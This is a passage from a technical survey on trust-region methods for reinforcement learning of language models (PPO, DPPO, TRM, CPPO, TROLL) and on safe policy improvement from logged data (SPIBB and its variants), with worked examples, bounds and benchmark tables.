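*Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) proves that the KL divergence can be unbounded even when the sampled action's ratio is bounded. Suppose the rollout policy gives three tokens the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the batch contains only the first token. That token's ratio can stay at 1 while the third token's probability falls towards zero and the KL divergence under the rollout policy goes to infinity. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) points out that TV stays bounded if every token's ratio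 does. For example, if every ratio is within 0.2 of 1, the TV is at most 0.1, but PPO does not ensure that this condition holds.

The small policy changes seen in PPO training are partly due to its optimizer settings. In *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021), PPO without clipping still kept the average KL divergence between successive policies low on eight simulated control tasks, because the learning rate was small.

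For language models, the ratio is also a poor measure of how much probability moves. Qi and colleagues compare the rare token of the earlier example with a common one:

| | Rare token | Common token |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout probability | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| New probability | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Ratio | 100 | 0.81 |
| Probability moved | 0.0099 | 0.19 |
| Outside the clipping interval at $\epsilon = 0.2$? | Yes | No |

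Clipping removes the incentive to raise the rare token's probability once it passes 0.00012, while the common token's probability can fall to 0.792 before clipping has any effect. Yet with rewards between 0 and 1, the rare token's change can alter the expected reward in that context by at most 0.0099, and the common token's change can alter it by up to 0.19.

Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems and found that it learned substantially faster when they removed clipping for tokens with a rollout probability below 0.1. Removing both the upper and lower limits for these tokens worked best. Removing only the upper limit brought little gain in speed, and removing only the lower one gave fast early learning followed by a decline. In a separate run, the tokens that clipping blocked most often included numbers and words such as "Wait" and "Since", which often begin a step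 of reasoning.

### Drift before any learning

The policy can differ from its rollout version before the first update, because the inference engine that generates text and the training engine that computes gradients add numbers in different orders and round them differently. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) shows this for identical Qwen3-8B weights, where the most likely token sometimes differs between the two engines.

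*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two ratios, whose product is the total:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}^{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{infer}}^{\text{old}}} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}^{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{train}}^{\text{old}}}}_{\text{update}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}^{\text{old}}}{\pi_{\text{infer}}^{\text{old}}}}_{\text{mismatch}}.$$

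Suppose the inference engine gives a token a probability of 0.010 and the training engine gives it 0.013 with the same weights, so the mismatch ratio is 1.3. If PPO clips the total ratio at 1.2, it blocks any increase in this token's probability from the start. If PPO clips only the update ratio at 1.2, the total ratio can reach 1.3 × 1.2 = 1.56 before clipping takes effect.

According to *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the numerical part of the mismatch stays roughly constant during training, while the part due to outdated weights grows with the updates. *FP8-RL* (2026) lists the usual remedies:

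- weighting each token by its probability ratio, with a cap on large weights or a mask for unreliable tokens or responses;
- for mixture-of-experts models, recording which subnetworks the inference engine used and using the same ones in training;
- making the engines' calculations match bit for bit;
- using the number format FP16, which has finer rounding than the common BF16.

Weighting a token by its own ratio corrects the probability of that token but not the probability of the text before it, so the surrogate's error remains.

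*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system that avoids much of the mismatch by using one engine and one set of weights for both tasks. Some responses still began under older weights. The developers could limit how outdated a response was, but they applied no off-policy constraint in their run.

### Masks for tokens and whole responses

Qi and colleagues' divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO) keeps PPO's one-sided rule but sets its threshold on divergence instead of on the ratio. It blocks a token's update if the update would push the token's ratio further from 1 and the divergence between the two next-token distributions already exceeds the threshold. The simplest version estimates TV from the sampled token alone, as the absolute change in its probability. A second version also tracks the 20 most likely tokens.

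With a TV threshold of 0.15, DPPO allows the rare token's change in the table but blocks further reductions in the common token's probability. With a threshold of 0.2, which Qi and colleagues used in most of their large runs, it allows both changes. Their KL version, with a threshold of 0.05 nats, blocks the common token's change because its divergence is 0.18 nats.

Both estimates can understate the true divergence but never overstate it, so neither can guarantee that an update stays inside the bound. If the distribution moves from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) and the batch contains the first token, the one-token estimate is 0 while the true TV is 0.2. The 20-token estimate is more accurate. In one run, the 20 tokens held 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9% after 100 steps, so the estimate was at most about 0.006 too low on average. That error is small compared with a threshold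 of 0.2, but large compared with the drift at which the bounds become informative.

Li and colleagues object to token-level rules in general because removing a token from the loss does not change how far apart the two policies are, so a violated bound stays violated. They also describe how clipping can fail when the inference and training engines disagree. If a token has a probability of 0.001 in the inference engine and 0.9 in the training engine, its ratio is 900. (The paper prints the two probabilities the other way round.) With a negative advantage, PPO's formula keeps the unclipped value, so a numerical discrepancy produces a gradient hundreds of times too large.

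Trust region masking (TRM) discards an entire response if the KL divergence at any of its tokens exceeds a limit. A variant limits the average divergence over the response instead. The strict test requires both policies' probabilities for the full vocabulary. Qwen3 has 151,936 possible tokens, so a response of 16,384 tokens requires about 2.5 billion stored numbers per policy.

TRM's guarantee applies only if the KL limit holds in every reachable context, in which case TRM discards nothing. If the limit fails anywhere, masking cannot restore the guarantee. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using the acceptance rate as a diagnostic, with a minimum of 70%, although strictly a single rejected response shows that the limit has failed. They also derive a guarantee that does not require the limit to hold everywhere, but its penalty includes the rejection rate, so at 70% acceptance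 the penalty is at least 0.3 on a reward between 0 and 1.

TRM also rejects long responses more often than short ones. If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking the limit, 90% of 1,000-token responses pass but only 20% of 16,000-token responses do.

### Budgets and projections

Cumulative prefix-divergence policy optimization (CPPO), from Mao and colleagues, turns the prefix budget described in the previous section into a token mask. The allowance for the next token shrinks when the text before it has already drifted too far:

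$$w_t D_t \le \min\big(\delta,\; \delta + b\,W_{t-1} - S_{t-1}\big).$$

Here $D_t$ is the TV at token $t$, $w_t$ is a weight that declines from 1 to 0.8 along the response, $S_{t-1}$ is the weighted drift so far, and $W_{t-1}$ is the sum of the weights so far. With $\delta = 0.15$ and $b = 0.015$, an average TV of 0.015 over the first 100 tokens leaves the next token the full allowance of 0.15. An average of 0.016 reduces the allowance to about 0.05. An average of 0.02 makes it negative, and CPPO then blocks every update that would push a ratio further from 1.

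For base models, which drift a lot early in training, Mao and colleagues set the budget $b$ for each response based on its drift. The budget ranges from a fixed minimum to twice that minimum, so responses that drift more can get a larger one. Like DPPO, CPPO blocks further movement but does not undo drift that has already happened.

*TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) projects the new distribution back into the trust region instead of setting a token's gradient to zero. For each token, it finds the distribution closest to the model's output among those whose KL divergence from the old policy is within a limit. This projected distribution is a weighted average of the two distributions' log-probabilities, rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the old policy is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the model now outputs (0.8, 0.15, 0.05), which has a KL divergence of 0.203 nats from the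 old policy. With a limit of 0.063 nats, the projection is halfway between them in log-probability, at (0.67, 0.22, 0.11).

The token still contributes a gradient because the method differentiates through the projection. To save memory, it keeps at most the 64 most likely tokens in each context, and 5 to 10 usually cover 99.999% of the probability.

The projected distribution obeys the limit, up to this approximation, but the model's output may not. Becker and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the output towards the projection, and they warn that without it the output could move arbitrarily far. The next batch comes from the model's output, not the projection, so a bound for the projected policy does not automatically cover the policy a developer would release.

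Two newer papers propose changes to other parts of these rules. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) observes that existing divergence masks use the sampled token's ratio to decide whether an update moves away from the rollout policy, and proposes a direction test that matches the divergence. *EPIC* (2026) clips the ratio for the whole text so far instead of for one token, and reports better reasoning performance than earlier clipping methods.

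### How well the methods train

Qi and colleagues tested stability by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve, so a stable method should approach 100% training accuracy. DPPO came close. Two methods without a trust region collapsed despite the low learning rates usual for language models. A PPO variant also collapsed when it measured ratios from probabilities recomputed by the training engine. DPPO collapsed too when the only change was to use these recomputed probabilities, which is good evidence that the trust region should be centred on the probabilities used for generation.

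To find the cause of the collapses, the researchers took an unstable method and blocked updates only on tokens that were in low-scoring responses and had already fallen in probability by at least 0.5. This stabilized training, although such updates made up no more than 0.5% of the total. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose to stabilize it. Developers often cap the ratios to reduce noise, but capping them at 3 made training less stable. The researchers still used a cap of 5 in their larger runs.

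A trust region does not need an importance ratio. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) describes a method that skips samples whose probability under the current policy is extreme, and stores no probabilities from the old policy. In 500-step runs on number puzzles and mathematics, the method was about as stable as GRPO, while GRPO without ratios or clipping collapsed.

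The broadest comparison comes from Mao and colleagues, who trained four Qwen3 models on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The scores are percentages of correct answers on three years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), averaged over 16 attempts per problem:

| Method | 1.7B, already post-trained | 1.7B base | 8B base | 30B mixture-of-experts base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.91 | 8.89 | 23.96 | 38.19 |
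| CISPO (capped ratios, no mask) | 28.82 | 11.87 | 29.58 | collapsed |
| DPPO | 28.19 | 10.90 | 28.89 | 49.23 |
| TRM, maximum | 25.21 | 9.72 | 26.73 | 20.27 |
| TRM, average | 26.87 | 11.70 | 27.98 | 48.96 |
| CPPO | 31.88 | 12.78 | 31.11 | 54.79 |

CPPO and DPPO used the same divergence estimate and basic threshold, so this comparison isolates the position weights and the prefix budget fairly well. In an ablation on the post-trained 1.7B model, each beat DPPO on its own, and using both did best. However, each score is the highest a method reached during training, measured on the same problems used for the comparison, which favours methods with noisy results. The three exams contain only 90 problems, so CPPO's lead of 1.88 points on the 1.7B base model amounts to fewer than two problems.

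TRM did better in its developers' tests. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base and found that limiting either the maximum KL to 0.05 or the average KL to 0.001 kept training stable. Limits twice as loose kept it stable only when used together. Adding PPO clipping to ratio-weighted updates made training less stable. In the comparison by Mao and colleagues, both forms of TRM also beat GRPO on the 8B model. The maximum rule may have done poorly on the 30B model because that model's responses were longer, at up to about 16,000 tokens, and because its sudden changes in subnetwork can produce isolated large divergences.

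Qi and colleagues ran five larger comparisons, four on variants of the 30B model and one on the 8B model. DPPO learned faster and reached higher final AIME scores than GRPO with a raised upper clipping limit. That version of GRPO collapsed in one of the comparisons. On the 30B base model, DPPO did better without recorded subnetwork choices than the other methods did with them.

Becker and colleagues compared projection with clipping on a held-out set of 1,024 mathematics problems. For Qwen3-8B, projection raised GRPO's success rate from 64.0% to 69.1% and PPO's from 60.2% to 71.5%. With GSPO, a variant that uses one ratio for the whole response, clipping ended at 0% and projection at 70.6%. On code tasks, the gains over clipping were 7 to 18 percentage points. Projection did not always outperform clipping, and the tests covered only dense models of up to 14 billion parameters.

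### Better training does not show that a bound held

These results show that the choice of rule affects stability and scores, but not that the updates stayed within the range where the bounds are informative. For each method, the table applies the tightest suitable bound from the previous section, assuming that the method's limit held in every context, the response is 4,096 tokens long, and rewards are between 0 and 1.

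| Method | Limit | Bound on the surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|
| PPO clipping | Every ratio within 0.2 of 1, so TV at most 0.1 | about 1,600 |
| DPPO | TV at most 0.2 | about 3,300 |
| TRM, maximum | KL at most 0.05 nats | about 2,600 |
| CPPO, with equal weights | Average TV at most 0.015 over every prefix | about 250 |

The value cannot change by more than 1, so all four bounds are vacuous. The measurements in the papers can't establish the limits either, because they are averages, which don't limit the maximum. Qi and colleagues track the average change in the sampled tokens' probabilities, and Li and colleagues track the average gap in log-probability between the engines.

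The 0.5 threshold in the experiment was too loose to guarantee anything about the surrogate, but it still prevented collapse. This suggests that these methods may work mainly because they block a few extreme updates, rather than because of any such guarantee.

### Many small updates

Small updates can add up to a large total drift. TV obeys the triangle inequality, so $k$ updates of at most $\alpha$ each can move the policy by up to $k\alpha$ in total. KL divergence can grow faster than the sum of its steps. Suppose a policy initially chooses between two answers with equal probability, and each update adds 0.04 to the log-odds of the first answer. No update has a TV above 0.01 or a KL divergence above about 0.0002 nats. After 100 updates, the first answer has a probability of 0.98. The KL divergences of the individual updates sum to about 0.01 nats, but the KL divergence of the final policy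 from the starting one is 0.60 nats.

If every update raises the true value, the final policy is better than the first, however far apart they are. Guaranteeing this requires exact advantages of the true reward, or bounds that account for all the errors in the estimated advantages. With estimates, the chance that at least one guarantee is false grows with the number of updates. To have 95% confidence in all of 100 updates, a developer who splits the permitted 5% chance of error evenly needs 99.95% confidence in each one.

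Keeping each update small does not guarantee that the final model stays close to the starting model. A developer who tested the starting model for harmful answers therefore cannot assume that the results still hold after training. If the reward does not measure harmfulness, it can rise at every update while harmful answers become more common.

A KL penalty relative to the fixed starting model addresses total drift because it depends on the policy's full distance from that model. With a reward between 0 and 1 and a penalty coefficient $\beta$, any policy that scores at least as well as the starting model on the penalized objective has an average KL divergence of at most $1/\beta$. For $\beta = 0.01$, that limit is 100 nats, well above the 2 nats at which Pinsker's limit on TV becomes vacuous. Guaranteeing at most 2 nats this way requires a $\beta$ of at least 0.5. Training with a small $\beta$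 may still end much closer to the starting model, but a developer has to measure the KL divergence to know.

Whether developers use the penalty depends on the source of the reward. Becker and colleagues describe it as a common feature of training on human preferences, where the fixed reference is typically the model after supervised fine-tuning. Their own method limits only the distance from the previous step's policy, and the DPPO, TRM and CPPO objectives also contain no term for the starting model. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models drop the penalty. DeepSeek takes an intermediate approach by periodically replacing the reference, which discourages drift within each block of steps but lets it accumulate across blocks.

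Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with DPPO on a learned reward and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of open-ended answers. After 150 steps, its length-adjusted win rate had risen from 59.4% to 80.9%. Between steps 150 and 450, the learned reward rose from 51 to 70, but the later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval. This is a sign of *overoptimization*, a fall in true reward while the proxy reward keeps rising, and DPPO's limit on each update did not prevent it.

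## Guaranteeing improvement from a fixed dataset

The training methods above collect new data after every update. But in medicine, crop management and industrial control, a developer often has only a log of past decisions and cannot try out a new policy before deploying it. *Safe policy improvement* is the task of using only the log to find a policy that is very likely to be no worse than the policy that generated the log. That policy is the reference policy $\mu$ in this section, and papers on the subject call it the *baseline*.

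The developer chooses a margin $\zeta$ and an error probability $\delta$. The new policy $\pi$ must then satisfy

$$\Pr\big(J(\pi) \ge J(\mu) - \zeta\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The probability is over random logs, so with $\delta = 0.05$, at most one log in 20 may lead to a policy that falls short of the baseline by more than $\zeta$. Always returning the baseline satisfies this condition, so a useful method must also improve on the baseline when the data allow it.

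The surrogate bound limits the error from a change in which states the policy visits. With a fixed dataset, scarce data are usually the bigger danger. A rare action may look good because the dataset contains only one or two examples of it that happened to turn out well, and an optimizer will favour such actions.

### Testing candidates on held-out data

The most direct method proposes a new policy and tests it on data that played no part in choosing it. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh developed this idea in 2015 as *high-confidence policy improvement*. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, describe the procedure as follows:

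1. Split the log into a training part and a test part.
2. Train a policy on the training part, and mix it with the baseline in 11 proportions, from 0% to 100% baseline.
3. Estimate the value of each mixture from the test part by importance sampling: multiply each run's return by the product of the probability ratios of its actions, then average over runs.
4. Compute a lower confidence limit for each estimate, and select the mixture with the highest limit.

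To meet the guarantee, the developer deploys the selected policy only if its lower limit is at least $J(\mu) - \zeta$, and otherwise keeps the baseline. Suppose the baseline has a value of 0.40, a candidate has an estimated value of 0.45, and the weighted returns have a standard deviation of 1.5. With 1,000 test runs, Student's t-test gives a 95% lower limit of 0.372, so the candidate fails at $\zeta = 0$. With 10,000 runs and the same estimate, the limit is 0.425 and the candidate passes.

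The t-test assumes that the average is normally distributed. This is false for small numbers of runs, as Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020) point out in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*. A limit without this assumption exists, but Laroche and colleagues found it too conservative in practice.

Testing several candidates weakens the guarantee in the same way as making many updates. Splitting a 5% error probability evenly among 11 candidates leaves 0.45% for each. *SNPL* (2025) uses a more elaborate correction, adding random noise to the limits and the passing threshold while narrowing down the candidates, so that the selection depends less on the particular data. It then corrects the remaining limits for the selection and picks the policy with the highest estimated value among those that pass. If none passes, it returns the baseline.

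Importance sampling works poorly for long runs. In the stay-or-leave example, the baseline leaves the rewarding state A with probability 0.01 at each step. Suppose a developer uses the baseline's logged runs to evaluate a policy that never leaves. Any run that leaves A gets a weight of zero. After 100 steps, 37% of the runs are still in A, each with a weight of 2.7. After 1,000 steps, only about one run in 23,000 is still in A, and it has a weight of 23,000. The method's advantage is that it needs no model of the environment, so the number of states does not matter.

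### Comparing policies across plausible models

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, use the log to build a model of the environment. The estimated probability of moving from state $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$ is the fraction of logged cases in which this happened. If the log contains the pair $(s,a)$ $n(s,a)$ times, a standard inequality limits the summed absolute error in these probabilities to

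$$e(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n(s,a)}\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. With probability at least $1-\delta$ this limit holds for all pairs at once. The *plausible models* are those that satisfy it everywhere.

Laroche and colleagues use a test environment with a 5 × 5 grid and four moves, for which $e(s,a)$ is $7.16/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$ at $\delta = 0.05$. The summed error cannot exceed 2, so the bound is vacuous for any state-action pair with fewer than 13 observations.

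Petrik and colleagues then look for the policy with the best worst-case gain over the baseline:

$$\max_\pi\; \min_{M}\; \big[J_M(\pi) - J_M(\mu)\big],$$

where $M$ ranges over the plausible models. The baseline has a gain of zero in every model, so the worst-case gain of the best policy cannot be negative. If the true environment is among the plausible models, the new policy is at least as good as the baseline.

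Both values in the bracket come from the same model. An example from the paper shows why this matters:

| | Value in model 1 | Value in model 2 | Worst-case gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Option A | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Option B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A or B with equal probability | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Neither option alone guarantees a gain, but a mixed policy that chooses between them at random does. A more common test compares the new policy's lowest value with the baseline's highest. The mixed policy fails this test because its lowest value is 1.5 and the baseline's highest is 2, but the baseline also fails when compared with itself.

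The new policy falls short of the best possible one by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\big(\bar e_{\text{best}} + \bar e_\mu\big),$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward and the two terms in brackets are the average model errors along the paths of the best policy and of the baseline. The factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ is the one from the surrogate bounds, with model error now in the place of drift. A developer who simply trusted the estimated model would get a bound that depends on the largest error anywhere.

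The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. Even finding the worst model for one fixed policy is NP-hard. Petrik and colleagues therefore propose an approximation that treats the baseline's own transitions as exactly known. Laroche and colleagues object that if the baseline gives every action some probability, this assumption removes all the uncertainty.

They also tried two simpler methods. One maximizes the worst-case value without comparing it with the baseline. On the grid, its policies stayed in the middle, where data were plentiful, and never went to the goal. The other subtracts a penalty of $\kappa/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$ from each reward. The theory calls for a $\kappa$ of at least 100 on this grid, but 0.003 worked best.

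### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche and colleagues' own method is safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB). It follows the baseline wherever the log contains too little data:

1. Count how often each state-action pair occurs in the log.
2. Mark every pair that occurs fewer than $N$ times as uncertain.
3. Estimate a model of the environment from the log.
4. Find the best policy in that model, subject to one constraint: every uncertain action keeps its baseline probability.

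In each state, the remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among the well-sampled ones. Their paper gives this example for a single state:

| Action | Estimated value | At least $N$ observations? | Baseline | SPIBB | Relaxed variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | No | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

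Action 4 looks best, but the evidence is limited, so its probability stays at 0.2. The relaxed variant can lower the probability of an uncertain action but never raise it. It often performed better in experiments, although it has no safety guarantee.

The trust regions of the previous section limit drift by about the same amount in every state, whereas SPIBB's limit depends on the counts. Suppose the baseline takes an action with probability 0.001 in a very common state where every action has at least $N$ observations. SPIBB can raise that probability to 1, which gives a TV of 0.999 and a KL divergence of 6.9 nats. In a state where every action is uncertain, it cannot change the policy at all.

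Let $\hat J$ be a policy's value in the estimated model and $V_{\max}$ the largest possible absolute return. The safety theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy is worse than the baseline by no more than

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \big[\hat J(\pi) - \hat J(\mu)\big].$$

(The paper's main text puts the logarithm outside the square root, but the proof has it inside.) The bracketed term is the estimated gain, which cannot be negative because copying the baseline everywhere is always allowed. If this gain is larger than the first term, $\zeta$ is negative and the theorem proves an improvement.

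The proof treats the uncertain actions as part of the environment. The policy then chooses only among actions with at least $N$ observations, so the model error for each choice is at most the square root in the formula. An error of $\epsilon$ changes the value of any permitted policy by at most $2\epsilon V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Applying this bound once to the new policy and once to the baseline gives the constant 4. Laroche and colleagues suspect that a constant of 2 would also work, which would reduce the required $N$ to a quarter, but they have no proof.

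### How much data the theorem requires

On the grid, the agent starts in one corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner. A move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time, sideways 20% and backwards 5%. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the baseline is worth 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. No return exceeds 1, so $V_{\max} = 1$. For $\delta = 0.05$ the logarithm is 25.6, and the first term of the theorem comes to

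| Threshold $N$ | Loss allowed, before subtracting the estimated gain |
|---|---|
| 10 | 181 |
| 20 | 128 |
| 2.05 million | 0.4 |
| 32.8 million | 0.1 |

The baseline is worth 0.4 and no return is negative, so no policy can fall more than 0.4 below the baseline. The guarantee is therefore uninformative until a pair has been observed about two million times, and a margin of 0.1 requires 33 million observations. The thresholds in the experiments were mostly between 5 and 100, so the theorem provides no useful guarantee for them.

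The theorem requires the same number of observations however predictable the environment is. In the stay-or-leave example, actions have deterministic outcomes, so one observation of each pair makes the estimated model exact. For a margin of 5, about a tenth of the baseline's value, the theorem still requires 827 million observations of a pair.

Some of the excess comes from the factor $2^{|S|}$, which allows for every state being reachable from every other in one step. It makes the required $N$ grow in proportion to the number of states. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, remove this factor by replacing each transition that has many possible outcomes with a chain of transitions that have two outcomes each. The replacement takes place only in the proof, so the algorithm stays the same. The logarithm becomes $\ln(8|S|^2|A|^2/\delta)$, in the form that Engelen, Pérez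 and Suilen (2025) give in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*. (They print $\zeta$ in the formula for $N$ where it should be $\zeta^2$.)

On the grid, this lowers the $N$ required for a margin of 0.1 from 32.8 million to 18.3 million. The reduction is much greater for large problems. With 1,000 states and four actions, $N$ falls by a factor of about 33. Wienhöft and colleagues also derive a tighter limit from the exact binomial distribution.

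### Results with much smaller thresholds

Laroche and colleagues generated logs of 10 to 10,000 runs on the grid, trained a policy on each log with every method, and computed its true value. They repeated this 100,000 times. Besides the average, they report the mean over the worst 1% of repetitions, called the 1% conditional value at risk (CVaR).

Ordinary batch learning, which treats the estimated model as exact, improved on the baseline on average, but the worst 1% of its results were far below the baseline, sometimes even with very large logs. This happened because the baseline took some actions so rarely that the log contained only one or two examples of them. The worst 1% of SPIBB's results stayed at or above the baseline, apart from slight losses when $N$ was low and the log had only 10 runs. High-confidence evaluation was also nearly safe, but its best setting was $\delta = 0.9$, a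 nominal confidence of 10%.

When a uniformly random policy generated the logs instead, ordinary learning was safe with logs of 100 runs or more, because the random policy tried every action often enough to reveal most of those that only seemed good. SPIBB still did better overall, although it was not completely safe when its threshold was 10 or less and the log held 20 runs or fewer.

The second test used randomly generated decision processes with four actions and four possible next states after each action. (The number of states is 50 in the main text and 25 in an appendix.) The baseline's value was a set fraction of the way from a uniformly random policy's value to the best policy's. At 10%, ordinary learning and the reward penalty had the best averages and were also safe, so SPIBB's caution brought no benefit. At 90%, Laroche and colleagues judged only the SPIBB methods to be safe.

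The paper counts small losses as "safe". On its scale, where the baseline scores 0 and the best policy scores 1, it describes −0.5 as still good. For the strong baseline, that means falling from 90% to 85% of the way up to the best policy. The paper says the theorem predicts such losses, but at $N = 10$ the theorem allows a loss of well over 100 times the largest possible return, so any result would be compatible with it. The experiments are good evidence for copying the baseline in rare situations, but they provide no evidence that the theorem's constants are realistic.

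### A budget instead of a threshold

SPIBB treats a pair with $N-1$ observations as unknown and a pair with $N$ as known. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace the threshold with an error budget $\epsilon$ for each state:

$$\sum_a e_Q(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a \mid s) - \mu(a \mid s)\big| \le \epsilon, \qquad e_Q(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n(s,a)}\ln\frac{2|S||A|}{\delta}}.$$

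Changing the probability of an action uses up more of the budget if the log contains few examples of it. One version of their guarantee limits the loss to $\epsilon V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. On the grid, a margin of 0.1 therefore needs a budget of 0.005. If probability moves between two actions with equal counts, the largest change this budget permits is

| Observations of each action | Largest permitted TV |
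|---|---|
| 100 | 0.006 |
| 10,000 | 0.061 |
| 1 million | 0.61 |
| 2.65 million | 1 |

The permitted drift grows with the square root of the number of observations. At most 0.012 of probability can move from an action with a million observations to one with 100, because the rare action uses nearly all of the budget.

Nadjahi and colleagues contrast this with TRPO and PPO, which limit each policy change regardless of how much data supports it. On a fixed dataset, such a limit is too conservative if change is always measured from the baseline. If the reference policy is instead replaced after every update, training ends at the same policy that ordinary batch learning would have found.

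The guarantee requires the new policy to have a non-negative estimated average advantage in every state. The true average advantage equals the estimated one plus the effect of errors in the action values. The budget limits that effect to $\epsilon V_{\max}$, so the true average advantage is at least $-\epsilon V_{\max}$ in every state. The bound then follows from the performance-difference identity, which averages the true advantage over the new policy's states and divides by $1-\gamma$. Because the lower limit holds in every state, the bound needs no term for the change in visited states.

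Nadjahi and colleagues considered this requirement too restrictive, and their algorithms satisfy it only if stopped after one round of policy iteration. Their second proof covers the full versions but adds the assumption that, after any state-action pair, the expected model error at the next pair is less than $1/\gamma$ times the error at the current one.

Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, show that this assumption fails even in very simple cases. Suppose a state has one action, which leads to one of two final states with equal probability. If the log contains the starting state 100 times, it contains each final state about 50 times, so the error at each final state is about $\sqrt2$ times as large as at the starting state. The assumption therefore fails for every discount factor $\gamma$ above 0.71. On the randomly generated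 processes, Scholl and colleagues found no baseline and log that satisfied it for any $\gamma$ above 0.6. The full versions of the soft method therefore have no valid safety proof, although they perform well in tests.

The proof for policies with non-negative advantages also needed a repair. It applied Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the error of an average of independent observations, to action values computed from the estimated model. Scholl and colleagues know of no justification for this step. They instead average the returns observed after each state-action pair, assume that these returns are independent, and replace $V_{\max}$ with the largest possible single return. Both values are 1 for the grid, so the figures in the table do not change.

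They then tested their repaired algorithm in a simulation of a boat that earns more the closer it gets to a waterfall, with 25 states and five actions. The baseline has a value of 29.5, and they chose a budget that guarantees at least 21.5. For the same margin of 8, SPIBB's formula requires about 2.07 million observations of a state-action pair at $\delta = 0.05$. (The paper prints 1.83 million, which corresponds to $\delta = 0.95$.) They left SPIBB out of the test because it would have returned the baseline.

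The table gives the mean value of the worst 1% of 10,000 runs. The second version of the repaired algorithm uses an inequality that accounts for the variance of the returns. DUIPI is an older method that estimates the variance of each action value and favours actions with low variance.

| Steps in the log | Repaired soft method | Repaired, with variance | DUIPI | DUIPI's lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
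| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

The guarantee of 21.5 held in every run by a wide margin, so it is probably much looser than necessary. It also stays below the baseline no matter how much data there is, because the developer fixes it in advance. DUIPI's limit rises with the data and eventually indicates a clear improvement, but it assumes normally distributed action values and ignores the correlations between them. When Scholl and colleagues tuned the soft methods for performance alone, the best setting was $\delta = 1$, which corresponds to a confidence level of zero.

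### When the baseline is unknown

SPIBB needs the baseline's action probabilities. A log of human decisions, such as a hospital's treatment records, does not contain them. Simão and colleagues estimate them by how often each action occurs in each state. If a method is safe when it knows the baseline, then using the estimate raises the permitted loss by

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|S||A| + 4\ln(1/\delta')}{2m}},$$

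where $m$ is the number of logged runs, and raises the error probability by $2\delta'$. For a process the size of the grid with $\delta' = 0.025$, the extra loss is 5.0 after 10,000 runs, and it takes about 25 million runs to bring it down to 0.1. A more cautious threshold does not reduce this term. It depends on the number of runs, not steps, since the steps within one run are not independent.

The practical cost of estimating the baseline was much smaller than this. Simão and colleagues tested both SPIBB and the soft method on a simulated helicopter with continuous positions and speeds. No state repeats exactly there, so the methods use *pseudo-counts*, which also count similar states. The baseline has an average value of 2.27. For 1,000 logs of each size, the table gives the share of new policies that beat this average and, in brackets, the value that 99% of them exceeded:

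| Method | 3,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| SPIBB, known baseline | 92.8% (1.90) | 99.2% (2.39) |
| SPIBB, baseline estimated by a neural network | 58.2% (1.43) | 97.3% (2.15) |
| Soft method, known baseline | 99.0% (2.31) | 100% (2.82) |
| Soft method, baseline estimated by a neural network | 76.0% (1.71) | 99.6% (2.47) |
| Reward penalty | 0.6% (−0.99) | 87.6% (0.23) |
| Ordinary deep Q-learning | 0.1% (−1.00) | 7.6% (−1.00) |

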